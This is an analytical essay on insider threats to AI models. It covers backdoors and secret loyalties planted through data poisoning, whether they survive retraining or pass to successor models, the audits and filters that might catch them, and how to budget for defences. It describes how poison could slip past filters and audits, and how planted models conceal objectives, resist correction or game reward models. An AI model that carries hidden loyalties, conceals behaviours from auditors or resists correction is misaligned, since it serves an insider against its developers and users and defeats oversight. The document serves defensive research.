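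The researchers then imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models German questions with English answers. In Pythia the backdoor almost stopped working. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These results may overstate how well safety training removes backdoors, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer that didn't know its model had a backdoor that made it switch to German would have no reason to assemble such a dataset.

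Two experiments from October 2026 followed backdoors through the kind of post-training that developers now use for AI agents. In one, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data and none of the post-training data. The backdoor made the finished agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rates were 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

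Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. The result also depended heavily on the trigger. With a different kind of trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model tested.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor to existing coding models that worked on every test prompt. Clean fine-tuning on software tasks reduced its success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. More clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model further but did not remove it. Nobody had specially prepared this backdoor to withstand later training.

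Part of the gap between the two experiments comes from the scoring, because Zhan and colleagues gave the model only one try at each prompt. The models, behaviours and points of insertion also differed, so the comparison does not show that poison in pre-training lasts better than a backdoor added later. Durability may also depend on the content of the later training. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) found that planted behaviours often survived further training on similar instructions but could weaken when the new data was less similar, such as computer code.

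A backdoor that works 20% of the time can still be valuable to someone who can try it repeatedly. If the tries are independent, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. But an insider who needs it to work on a single try at a particular moment in a crisis would have an 80% chance of failing. Later training may therefore reduce b, the benefit in each generation in the earlier calculation, even when the alteration survives.

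### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data, which a developer might do to make it harmless, can have the opposite effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German, it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the trigger was present, and never without it.

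Adding clean examples also strengthened harmful behaviour, though less dramatically. An untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under a particular system prompt. Training on poisoned examples alone raised this only to 6.7%, but training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that comparing poisoned examples with clean ones helps the model learn when the hidden behaviour applies.

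This is consistent with the slow fading in Pythia, because Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, whereas Souly and colleagues added clean data after the backdoor already worked. The effect was strongest when the clean and poisoned data were very similar, and it mostly weakened or disappeared with general instruction data. Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training, and their language models had at most 8 billion weights. Still, a company that trains a small model on a suspicious dataset and sees nothing unusual cannot assume that the dataset will remain harmless in a larger mixture.

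### When the insider has to act

Banerjee imagines a year-long training run in which an insider plants a secret loyalty in month nine. The company's legitimate training in the last three months might remove it, so Banerjee argues that the insider has to make the model resist correction as well as be loyal. That is a second difficult task, and a model that resisted too obviously could attract attention.

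Simple backdoors have survived without any such resistance. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues trained their models to protect the planted behaviours. A rare trigger may never come up in later training, which then has little direct effect on the model's response to it, although the gradual decline in Pythia shows that even an unused backdoor can fade. A broad loyalty would influence many more of the model's answers, so later training would be more likely to correct them. Banerjee's argument therefore applies better to a broad loyalty than to a backdoor.

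Banerjee also asks whether defenders could train a model to resist having a loyalty inserted, and is unsure. One difficulty is that such a model might not distinguish an insider's changes from the company's own. It could then resist an authorised correction, including the removal of a loyalty it already had.

If an insider adds the loyalty last, it doesn't have to survive further training until the company updates the model, but companies keep updating their models. If the results of Zhan and colleagues apply more widely, an update using reinforcement learning, like the one that produced Olmo 3.1, might leave a backdoor mostly intact, while another round of fine-tuning would be more likely to weaken or remove it.

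Some evidence suggests that timing matters less for broad tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding text that portrays AI systems behaving well. After post-training, models given extra text of this kind showed low rates of misalignment, whichever training stage it was added in. But this text encouraged the same good conduct that post-training rewards. Post-training would not reinforce a hidden loyalty in this way, and might push the model in the other direction.

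### Why early poison is hard to aim

The failed attack in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that poison in pre-training data can have a lasting effect other than the one intended. After safety training, the trigger still changed the model's answers drastically, but they were often incoherent text instead of the harmful instructions the attacker wanted.

The insider would also struggle to find out in time whether the poison has worked. Souly and colleagues explain that a model in pre-training will normally continue a harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor, so nobody can tell whether a trigger overcomes the model's refusals until safety training has taught it to refuse. Hu and colleagues' attack rarely succeeded at the end of pre-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. The success rate rose only after fine-tuning had taught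 the model that format. An insider who tested the base model could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed, and by the time a better test was possible, the pre-training run would be over.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the final success rate ranged from 13.1% to 92.7% depending on the size of the model, so an insider who tested the poison on a small model would have predicted poorly how it would work on a large one. The order of the data, which the insider may not control, also matters. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned examples could succeed at one point in fine-tuning and fail at another.

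Later training can occasionally make a backdoor more precise. In Pythia, further training on clean data made the backdoor less likely to respond to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This helps an insider who relies on a fixed phrase, but a planted loyalty has to guide the model in situations the insider never described.

Banerjee gives the example of a loyalty to Kim Jong Un that is meant to appear only when users discuss the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, and people would probably notice. Banerjee sees little evidence so far that such mistakes will stop attackers, since the narrow loyalties researchers have built mostly behaved as intended. But those researchers fine-tuned already pre-trained models, so we can infer little from their success about whether poisoning the pre-training data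 would be as precise.

### From one model to its successor

If the company builds the successor by training the old weights further, the planted change only has to survive more training, as it would within a single model. It is harder for the change to reach a new base model trained from scratch.

A new base model trained on old poisoned data can learn the change afresh, even if the change did not survive in the previous model. The findings of Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger successor would not need more poisoned documents than its predecessor did, but their largest run used 260 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Olmo 3's main pre-training run. The change would also not carry over this way if the company dropped the documents from its archive or a new filter caught them.

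The altered model's outputs could also pass the change to a model trained on them, even if the text seems unrelated to the change, as Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when researchers ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found such effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

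This experiment partly answers what happens if an insider edits a system prompt for a week while the model is writing training data. The teacher had its preference only because of its instructions, and the student kept the preference without those instructions. A prompt edit can therefore leave a trace in another model even after the company reverses the edit.

That trace may be much weaker in a real training run, because a commercial model learns from many sources, while the student learned only from the teacher's numbers. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. Their own result was different because it involved a trigger. Mixing in other data may therefore remove a general preference but strengthen a behaviour that appears only in certain conditions.

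Cloud and colleagues also found that transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports mixed results from later experiments, ranging from little transfer between different base models to clear transfer. Products and updates built on the same base would meet the condition. If the condition holds strictly, a preference that spread through a model's outputs would stop spreading when the company moved to a new base.

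Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile even when the base is the same. In one setting, a student model trained by a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for an untrained model. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. This could seriously limit transfer in practice, since developers are likely to adjust all the weights in their main training runs. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer without such an add-on, so adjusting all the weights may not prevent it.

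*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and skills, as well as preferences, can pass between models in this way. In one test, a teacher model counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, though it remained far below the teacher's.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) comes closest to testing several generations. The researchers gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and passed it through ten successive students, running the process three times. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number sequences written by the previous one. The preference faded slowly. Without a system prompt, the tenth student did not express it, but the researchers could bring it back by applying what that student had learned to the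 original model. These generations were much more alike than a company's would be, because no student had a new base or was larger or more capable than the last.

None of these experiments tests whether a loyal model would deliberately pass on its loyalty while doing its developer's research. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future. Models have improved considerably since, so that judgement may be out of date. Deliberate transfer would not require the two models to share a base model, since the loyal model could choose or write whatever training data the new one needed to become loyal.

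### An experiment with real successors

So far, researchers have shown that fixed responses and simple preferences can last. A loyalty also requires a model to understand what its principal wants and to judge when helping would be too risky. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a large gap between these simpler behaviours and a loyalty, even when the model has learned to favour a particular country. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers have built narrow loyalties but do not know whether current methods can produce broad ones. Until someone builds a broad loyalty, nobody can measure how well it survives later training or whether the next model inherits it.

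As a useful first step, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pre-training runs, use different amounts of data for each, and see which still work in the finished model. This would show whether the results from small models hold at commercial scale. The extra cost would be small because developers would be training the model anyway. The experiment would not cover broad loyalties, and developers would also have to check the next model to learn whether it inherits the backdoors.

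A more decisive experiment would follow a harmless loyalty to an invented organisation through at least two generations of models that the company never released. Researchers would plant the loyalty in separate copies during pre-training, midway through post-training and at the end. Other staff would then complete the training as usual, without knowing which copies had been altered. Each finished copy would contribute to several successors with new base models. One successor would reuse the copy's training data, another would learn from its outputs, and the copy would help design and train a third. Successors of an unaltered model would serve as a comparison.

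The test would have to include situations that the planted data never mentioned, such as choosing a supplier when the invented organisation was slightly worse than its rivals. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a memorised preference for loyalty. Because the company could afford many small models but only a few large ones, it would need to test several sizes to see whether the loyalty lasted better in larger models.

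Suppose the loyalty survived every update but disappeared whenever the company trained a new base model on fresh data. In the earlier calculation, r would be high from one update to the next and close to zero when the base model changed. An insider could then expect a planted loyalty to last perhaps a year or two, depending on how long the company kept each base model. If the loyalty could reach a new base model through the old model's outputs or its work on training, even a brief change to a model that helped with training could matter for much longer. A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, because a more capable model might pass on the loyalty even if the tested one did not. The company would have to repeat the experiment as its models did more of the work of building their successors.

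## Whether a longer-lasting change is easier or harder to find

The earlier calculation treated durability (r) and the chance of escaping discovery (q) as independent, but they may be linked. If longer-lasting changes were always easier to find, an insider would have to accept a higher risk of discovery to gain durability, and a company could worry less about the most durable attacks.

### More time to be caught

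A change that lasts longer goes through more audits. Suppose a company audits its models every year and each audit has a 20% chance of finding a planted backdoor. The company has a 20% chance of finding a backdoor that lasts one year and a 67% chance of finding one that lasts five. But the 67% figure assumes the audits are independent. If the company repeats the same tests, a backdoor that passed once will probably pass again. At worst, the tests can detect one backdoor in five and always miss the others, so the later audits add nothing until somebody invents a better test.

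Tests improve over time, so an insider who plants a long-lasting change today has to hide it from methods that nobody has published yet. But a short-lived change may face those methods too. If the company keeps the weights of retired models, auditors can re-examine them years later, including those of a swapped model that was in service for only a week.

A lasting change also has more chances to activate by mistake. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a simple backdoor into a model with 7 billion weights, so that one odd sentence, the trigger, made it declare its love for a politician. Partway through training, the model gave this reply to 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger. Further training reduced the rate to 1%, which would still mean 10,000 strange replies in a million similar conversations.

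On the other hand, a change that is rarely active gives auditors little to observe. If a trigger comes up in one conversation in ten million, an auditor who reads a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the general point. In models with planted clinical biases, it reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its bias into words and how often an auditor working from the model's outputs succeeded.

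### Behaviour, source and author

People can notice that a model behaves strangely without knowing what caused the behaviour or who was responsible. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, which anyone could see. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal workings. They found signs that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led them to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

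Those examples were apparently a mistake. If an insider had added them on purpose, investigators could not have identified that person from the text alone. They would have needed the provenance record and its list of approvals.

Noticing a changed behaviour, finding its source and identifying its author can differ greatly in difficulty for the same change. Users noticed Grok's altered answers within days and xAI quickly found the edited prompt, but the public still doesn't know who edited it. With poisoned pre-training data, the company might not notice the behaviour for years, and would then have to search trillions of tokens for the cause. The author might be an employee or a stranger who edited a web page. Durability probably hinders the search for the source and author more than it hinders noticing the behaviour, because over time records disappear and the data may pass through several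 models.

### What a data filter would have to catch

Filters can stop poisoned pre-training data before any model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate how accurate these filters would have to be with a hypothetical model that has 5 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total. They assume that the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, with an average length of 1,150 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit 250,000 for 250 to get through.

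| Share of poison caught | Poisoned documents needed | Poisoned tokens | Share of all tokens | Documents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.003 parts per million | 0 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.3 parts per million | 24,750 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 2.9 parts per million | 249,750 |

The example assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with about 385 times as many weights and training tokens as the largest one in the original experiment. A loyalty would also need more poison than a backdoor that produces gibberish. In Lamerton and Roger's fine-tuning experiments, a simple backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, while a narrow loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. If the same ratio held in pre-training, the attacker would have to submit about 17 million documents to get past the better filter,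 which would still be only 0.02% of the data.

Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never flags a clean document, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. At 1,150 tokens each, the training set contains about 87 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would flag 87 million, and only about one flagged document in 350 would be poisoned. The company could discard them all and lose only 0.1% of its data, which might do little harm unless the false alarms were concentrated in valuable material such as code. But nobody could read 87 million documents, so staff might never realise there had been an attack.

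If there were no false alarms, the attack would be much harder to hide than the example suggests. Every flagged document would be proof of tampering, and 249,750 of them would surely start an investigation. Staff could then use those documents to look for the 250 they had missed.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, independently of the others. Documents written to teach the same behaviour will often resemble one another, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An insider who knows how the filter works has a better chance of writing 250 that all pass. An insider who can add files after the filtering needs only 250, however accurate the filter is. The example therefore describes an outsider's problem better than an insider's. Defending against an insider depends more on who can write to the filtered dataset than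 on the filter's accuracy.

### Checking outputs and checking data

Lamerton and Roger compared audits of a finished model with checks of its training data. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to side with one politician when a user expressed certain views and to behave normally otherwise. The models sided with the politician in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger this behavior.

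Auditors who saw only the models' outputs and did not know the principal found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew which circumstances activated the loyalty. When they knew the principal but not the circumstances, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the technique and the model.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% one of three. These samples are very small, and the monitor probably missed many poisoned conversations, since 100 random conversations from the 12.5% dataset should include about 12 poisoned ones and only five received the top rating. Still, a company needs to find only one poisoned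 conversation to start an investigation.

This result is compatible with the pessimistic filter example because the proportion of poison in even the least poisoned of these datasets was about 10,000 times as high as in that example. At three parts per million, a random sample of 100 documents would include a poisoned one about 0.03% of the time. Spot checks are therefore more promising for a small post-training dataset that an insider has heavily altered than for a huge pre-training collection. Screening a small dataset can still fail, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect several recently published kinds of disguised poison.

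### What auditors gain from training data and model internals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether people can find a planted objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

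The model had learned about the errors from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. An auditor had to discover that dozens of odd habits had this one cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". In a later version of the test, AI agents replaced the human teams. They succeeded with a tool for reading the model's internals when the tool was trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the tool's training data left out the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way to search the training data for incriminating text.

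Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, into English. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both train together to make the reconstruction more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors with this tool found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data that implanted it. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time.

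A company could run such an audit repeatedly. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success, but somebody would have to recognise the right report among several wrong ones. The tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details, and producing them takes too much computation for routine monitoring of long transcripts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims and adapted the method to longer transcripts. It also found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

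Auditors who could search only the pre-training documents did better than those who could search all the data. When post-training data was available, the auditors mostly looked there, but the fictional study was in the pre-training data. A company that expects tampering to be recent could overlook an older change in the same way.

Reading a model's internals is also not clearly better than asking good questions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent using ordinary chat included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which used another AI model to write many different texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools that examined internals did worse, and sometimes made the agent less successful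 than with chat alone.

A rarely active behaviour can leave evidence outside the situations that activate it. One of the planted behaviours resembled a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Using this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

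These figures are hard to apply to a company's own audits. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. The agent's average success rate across tools also varied with how the researchers had trained the models, from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than today's best models, so a current auditor might do considerably better.

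Some methods look for a backdoor without waiting for it to act. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner, which tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a backdoor's trigger, which could tell auditors where to look, although none of the phrases set off the backdoor.

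Auditors can also compare a suspect model with the base model it came from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a model with 4 billion weights. The best method produced lists of words associated with the difference between the two models, and a word that revealed the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would have to recognise that word without knowing it beforehand. No single method withstood every attempt to hide the backdoor.

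The comparison assumes the base model is clean. If an insider poisoned the pre-training data, both models may contain the backdoor, and comparing them might not reveal it. This kind of change might be harder to find with this method than one added later, even though it could affect many more models.

### Testing for loyalty to named people

Auditors who suspect a loyalty can test the model for favouritism towards particular people. They need to compare the results with those from an unaltered model, which can also seem loyal. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor whom the loyalty served and what circumstances activated it. Their smallest unaltered model then seemed loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the altered version.

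They therefore repeated their tests on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. In one set of tests, the model behaved loyally 18% of the time for the principal and 4–8% of the time for the others. A gap like this is better evidence of loyalty than a high rate for one person alone, because the wording of the questions might cause a high rate.

The comparison worked only when the auditor also knew what activated the loyalty. An automated auditor that knew only the principal found no meaningful difference between the politicians. A real auditor would have to try many combinations of principal and circumstance. With Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 25,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 insiders in the same way would take 2 million. Lamerton and Roger consider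 searching even a moderately broad set of possibilities too expensive, although a large developer could probably afford the 25,000-conversation audit.

False alarms would also accumulate. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of combinations would flag about 60 of the 1,250 in the smaller audit, even if the model was clean. Auditors would have to retest those with new conversations.

The auditors' choice of people to compare with the principal matters too. A model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples also supported some politicians similar to the principal. Auditors would do better to include both close allies and opponents, because they could miss part of such a loyalty if they used only allies, and could mistake an ordinary political slant for personal loyalty if they used only opponents. They would also have to update the list, since a loyalty planted years ago might serve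 somebody who was not prominent then.

### How repeated audits create the trade-off

The longer any one kind of change lasts, the more likely it usually is to be found, because users and auditors have more chances to notice it. But this pattern can reverse when comparing different kinds of change. A rare trigger can protect a backdoor from later training and also hides it from auditors, while a broad loyalty is more exposed to both. The backdoor could therefore last longer and be harder to find.

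Whether extra time is dangerous for the insider also depends on what the company does after release. Suppose an audit at release has a 20% chance of exposing a change, and the company never checks again. As in the earlier calculation, the insider gains 1 in each generation the change is active and loses 8 if caught. A change that lasts one generation is worth −0.6 on average, a benefit of 1 minus an expected penalty of 1.6. A durable change with r = 0.9 has the same expected penalty but is active for an average of 8.2 generations, so it is worth 6.6.

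If every later generation also brings an independent 20% chance of discovery, the value of the durable change falls to −2.1, and durability becomes a disadvantage. Repeating the same release audit would not achieve this if it misses the change for the same reason each time. Later audits have to use new methods or information, which the company can apply to old models only if it has kept their weights and training data.

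## How to divide a limited security budget

Signing weights, recording training data, monitoring staff and re-auditing old models all draw on the same money and engineers. A company that cannot do everything has to choose between defending against attacks that are fairly likely but do modest harm and attacks that are unlikely but could do very great harm. A common way to compare them is by expected loss, the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do.

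### Expected losses

The numbers in this table are invented. A loss of 1 stands for the harm from a typical covert prompt edit.

| Route | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Model swap | 3% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Data poisoning | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |

A company that prepared for the most likely attack would start with prompts. But data poisoning accounts for 93% of the total expected loss, even though the company would suffer it only once in 200 years on average. Data poisoning ranks above model swaps as long as its yearly chance exceeds 0.03%, because a 0.03% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 0.3, the same as for model swaps.

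Nobody has measured that chance, and companies won't soon have enough experience to estimate it well. If ten companies each went ten years without a poisoning attack, the true yearly chance could still be as high as about 3%, a hundred times the 0.03% at which the ranking changes. Showing with reasonable confidence that the chance was below 0.03% would take about 10,000 company-years without an attack. Because the attack is covert, the companies also couldn't be sure that none had happened. The loss of 1,000 units is just as uncertain. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, poisoning would rank below swaps if it did less than 60 units of harm.

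US agencies have used similar formulas to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that such formulas can be a poor guide to spending. One problem is that the chance of an attack and the harm it does may rise together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI models will soon be able to pass on a secret loyalty. If they can't, the yearly chance of poisoning is 0.1% and the loss would be 100. If they can, insiders have more reason to try it, so the chance is 0.9% and the loss would be 1,900. The average chance is still 0.5% and the average loss is still 1,000. Multiplying these averages gives 5, but the expected yearly loss is 8.6.

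When the probabilities are unknown, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) recommends considering every probability that fits the evidence and picking the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. If the chance of poisoning could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, its expected loss lies between 0.1 and 10, and a cautious company would prepare for 10. This avoids false precision, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range. Someone who thinks 0.02% is the highest plausible figure would put swaps first.

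Another approach is to choose which attacker to defend against instead of estimating a probability. In a report on protecting the technical insights behind AI models, RAND defines five security levels, matched to five levels of attacker capability, and describes what a company would need at each. A company could decide, for example, that no single engineer should be able to alter a model, and then buy whatever that requires. RAND lets each organisation judge which insights are worth the cost of protecting, so a company that can't afford every measure on the list would still need a way to rank them.

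### What each defence costs

Risks of the same size can differ in how much a company can reduce them for a given sum. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) used simulations to compare ways of choosing which projects to fund. Choosing by simple measures of risk sometimes achieved only 60% of the best possible risk reduction with the same budget. Ranking projects by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets, which paid for very few projects.

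Invented costs for three defences show how much this can change the order:

| Defence | Engineer-years | Share of loss prevented | Yearly loss prevented | Prevented per engineer-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt review | 1 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Signed weights | 5 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Training record | 100 | 40% | 2 | 0.02 |

Prompt review is now the best use of an engineer-year, and the training record is the worst. A company with 106 engineer-years can complete all three defences and should probably start with the two smaller ones, which it can finish quickly. If half a training record is useless, a company with only 100 has to choose between the record and the other two defences. The record would prevent a loss of 2, compared with 0.32 for the other two together, so the record is better unless the yearly chance of poisoning is below 0.08%. If half a record is worth about half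 as much as a full one, the company can complete the two smaller defences first and spend its remaining engineer-years on records for the most important datasets.

Cox's simulations assumed that projects don't affect one another. In AI security they often do, because an insider who finds one route closed may use another, and because some defences are of little use without others.

### Insiders who change their plans

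Unlike a flood, an insider can adapt to the defender's security budget, and may even have helped to write it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids the ones at the top. This makes the ranking wrong, because the attacks it lists as most likely will not happen.

Secrecy doesn't fully solve this, since the attacker can also do research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan and reduce its toll to 100,000, or partly protect against both and reduce the toll of either to 200,000. An attacker who has to choose without further information will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

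But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if not, the attacker tries A. Splitting the defence then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. An insider at an AI company may be able to find out what would work by reading the data filters or testing a replacement model before using it, which is a reason to spread spending more widely than a list of the most likely attacks would suggest.

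An attacker's own research can also discourage them. If the attacker in this example can investigate both plans, there is a 28% chance that they will find neither would work and not attack. A company might therefore benefit from telling staff that it checks weights and logs every dataset, while sharing the details of its filters with only a small group.

Payment-card fraud in Britain shows how attackers respond when one method is blocked. After banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply, as Böhme and Moore (2010) recount in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its speed.

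Other evidence suggests that such shifts, which criminologists call displacement, often don't happen. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the review found displacement in 26% of the 572 comparisons it examined. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. Offenders changed tactics, the closest parallel to an insider changing routes, in 22% of 49 comparisons.

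These studies mostly covered ordinary crimes, and researchers may have missed offenders who switched to offences that are harder to detect, as an insider would by moving from prompts to training data. Highly motivated offenders are also more likely to switch than opportunists. The xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025, apparently to help the company, would probably not have spent months poisoning data if a reviewer had rejected the edit, but an insider recruited by a state might have.

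Even if few blocked insiders switch to another attack, the switching could matter because some attacks cause much larger losses than others. In the first table, stopping every covert prompt edit saves 0.1 a year. If one in ten of the blocked insiders successfully swapped the model instead, the extra loss would cancel that saving. If they turned to data poisoning, one success in a thousand would be enough to cancel it. A company can make switching harder by limiting each employee's access, so that someone who can edit prompts cannot also write to training data or replace weights.

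Böhme and Moore also ask whether defenders should wait to see which attacks occur. In their model, a company faces 25 possible threats and is moderately unsure which one would be cheapest for an attacker. If it must choose all its defences at the start, it buys 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. If it can add defences later, it starts with nine and uses the early attacks to decide where to spend next. It suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but its return on security spending is 53% instead of 31%.

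This is a reasonable way to manage prompt edits, which people usually notice and a company can quickly reverse. It does not suit data poisoning, because Böhme and Moore's model assumes that each successful attack costs $25,000, against an asset worth $1 million, and that the defender always learns what happened. A company might not discover a poisoned dataset for years, and the first case could be catastrophic. Böhme and Moore also point out that their model counts only the company's own losses. If a secretly loyal AI model helped someone seize power, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a budget that made sense for its shareholders could be far too small for everyone else.

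The total budget may also need to be larger than simple models suggest. Gordon-Loeb, a standard model of security investment, leaves out the attacker's decisions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds them and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more. The best level of spending can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so gradual yearly increases may not be the right response to a growing threat.

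### Davidson's three plans

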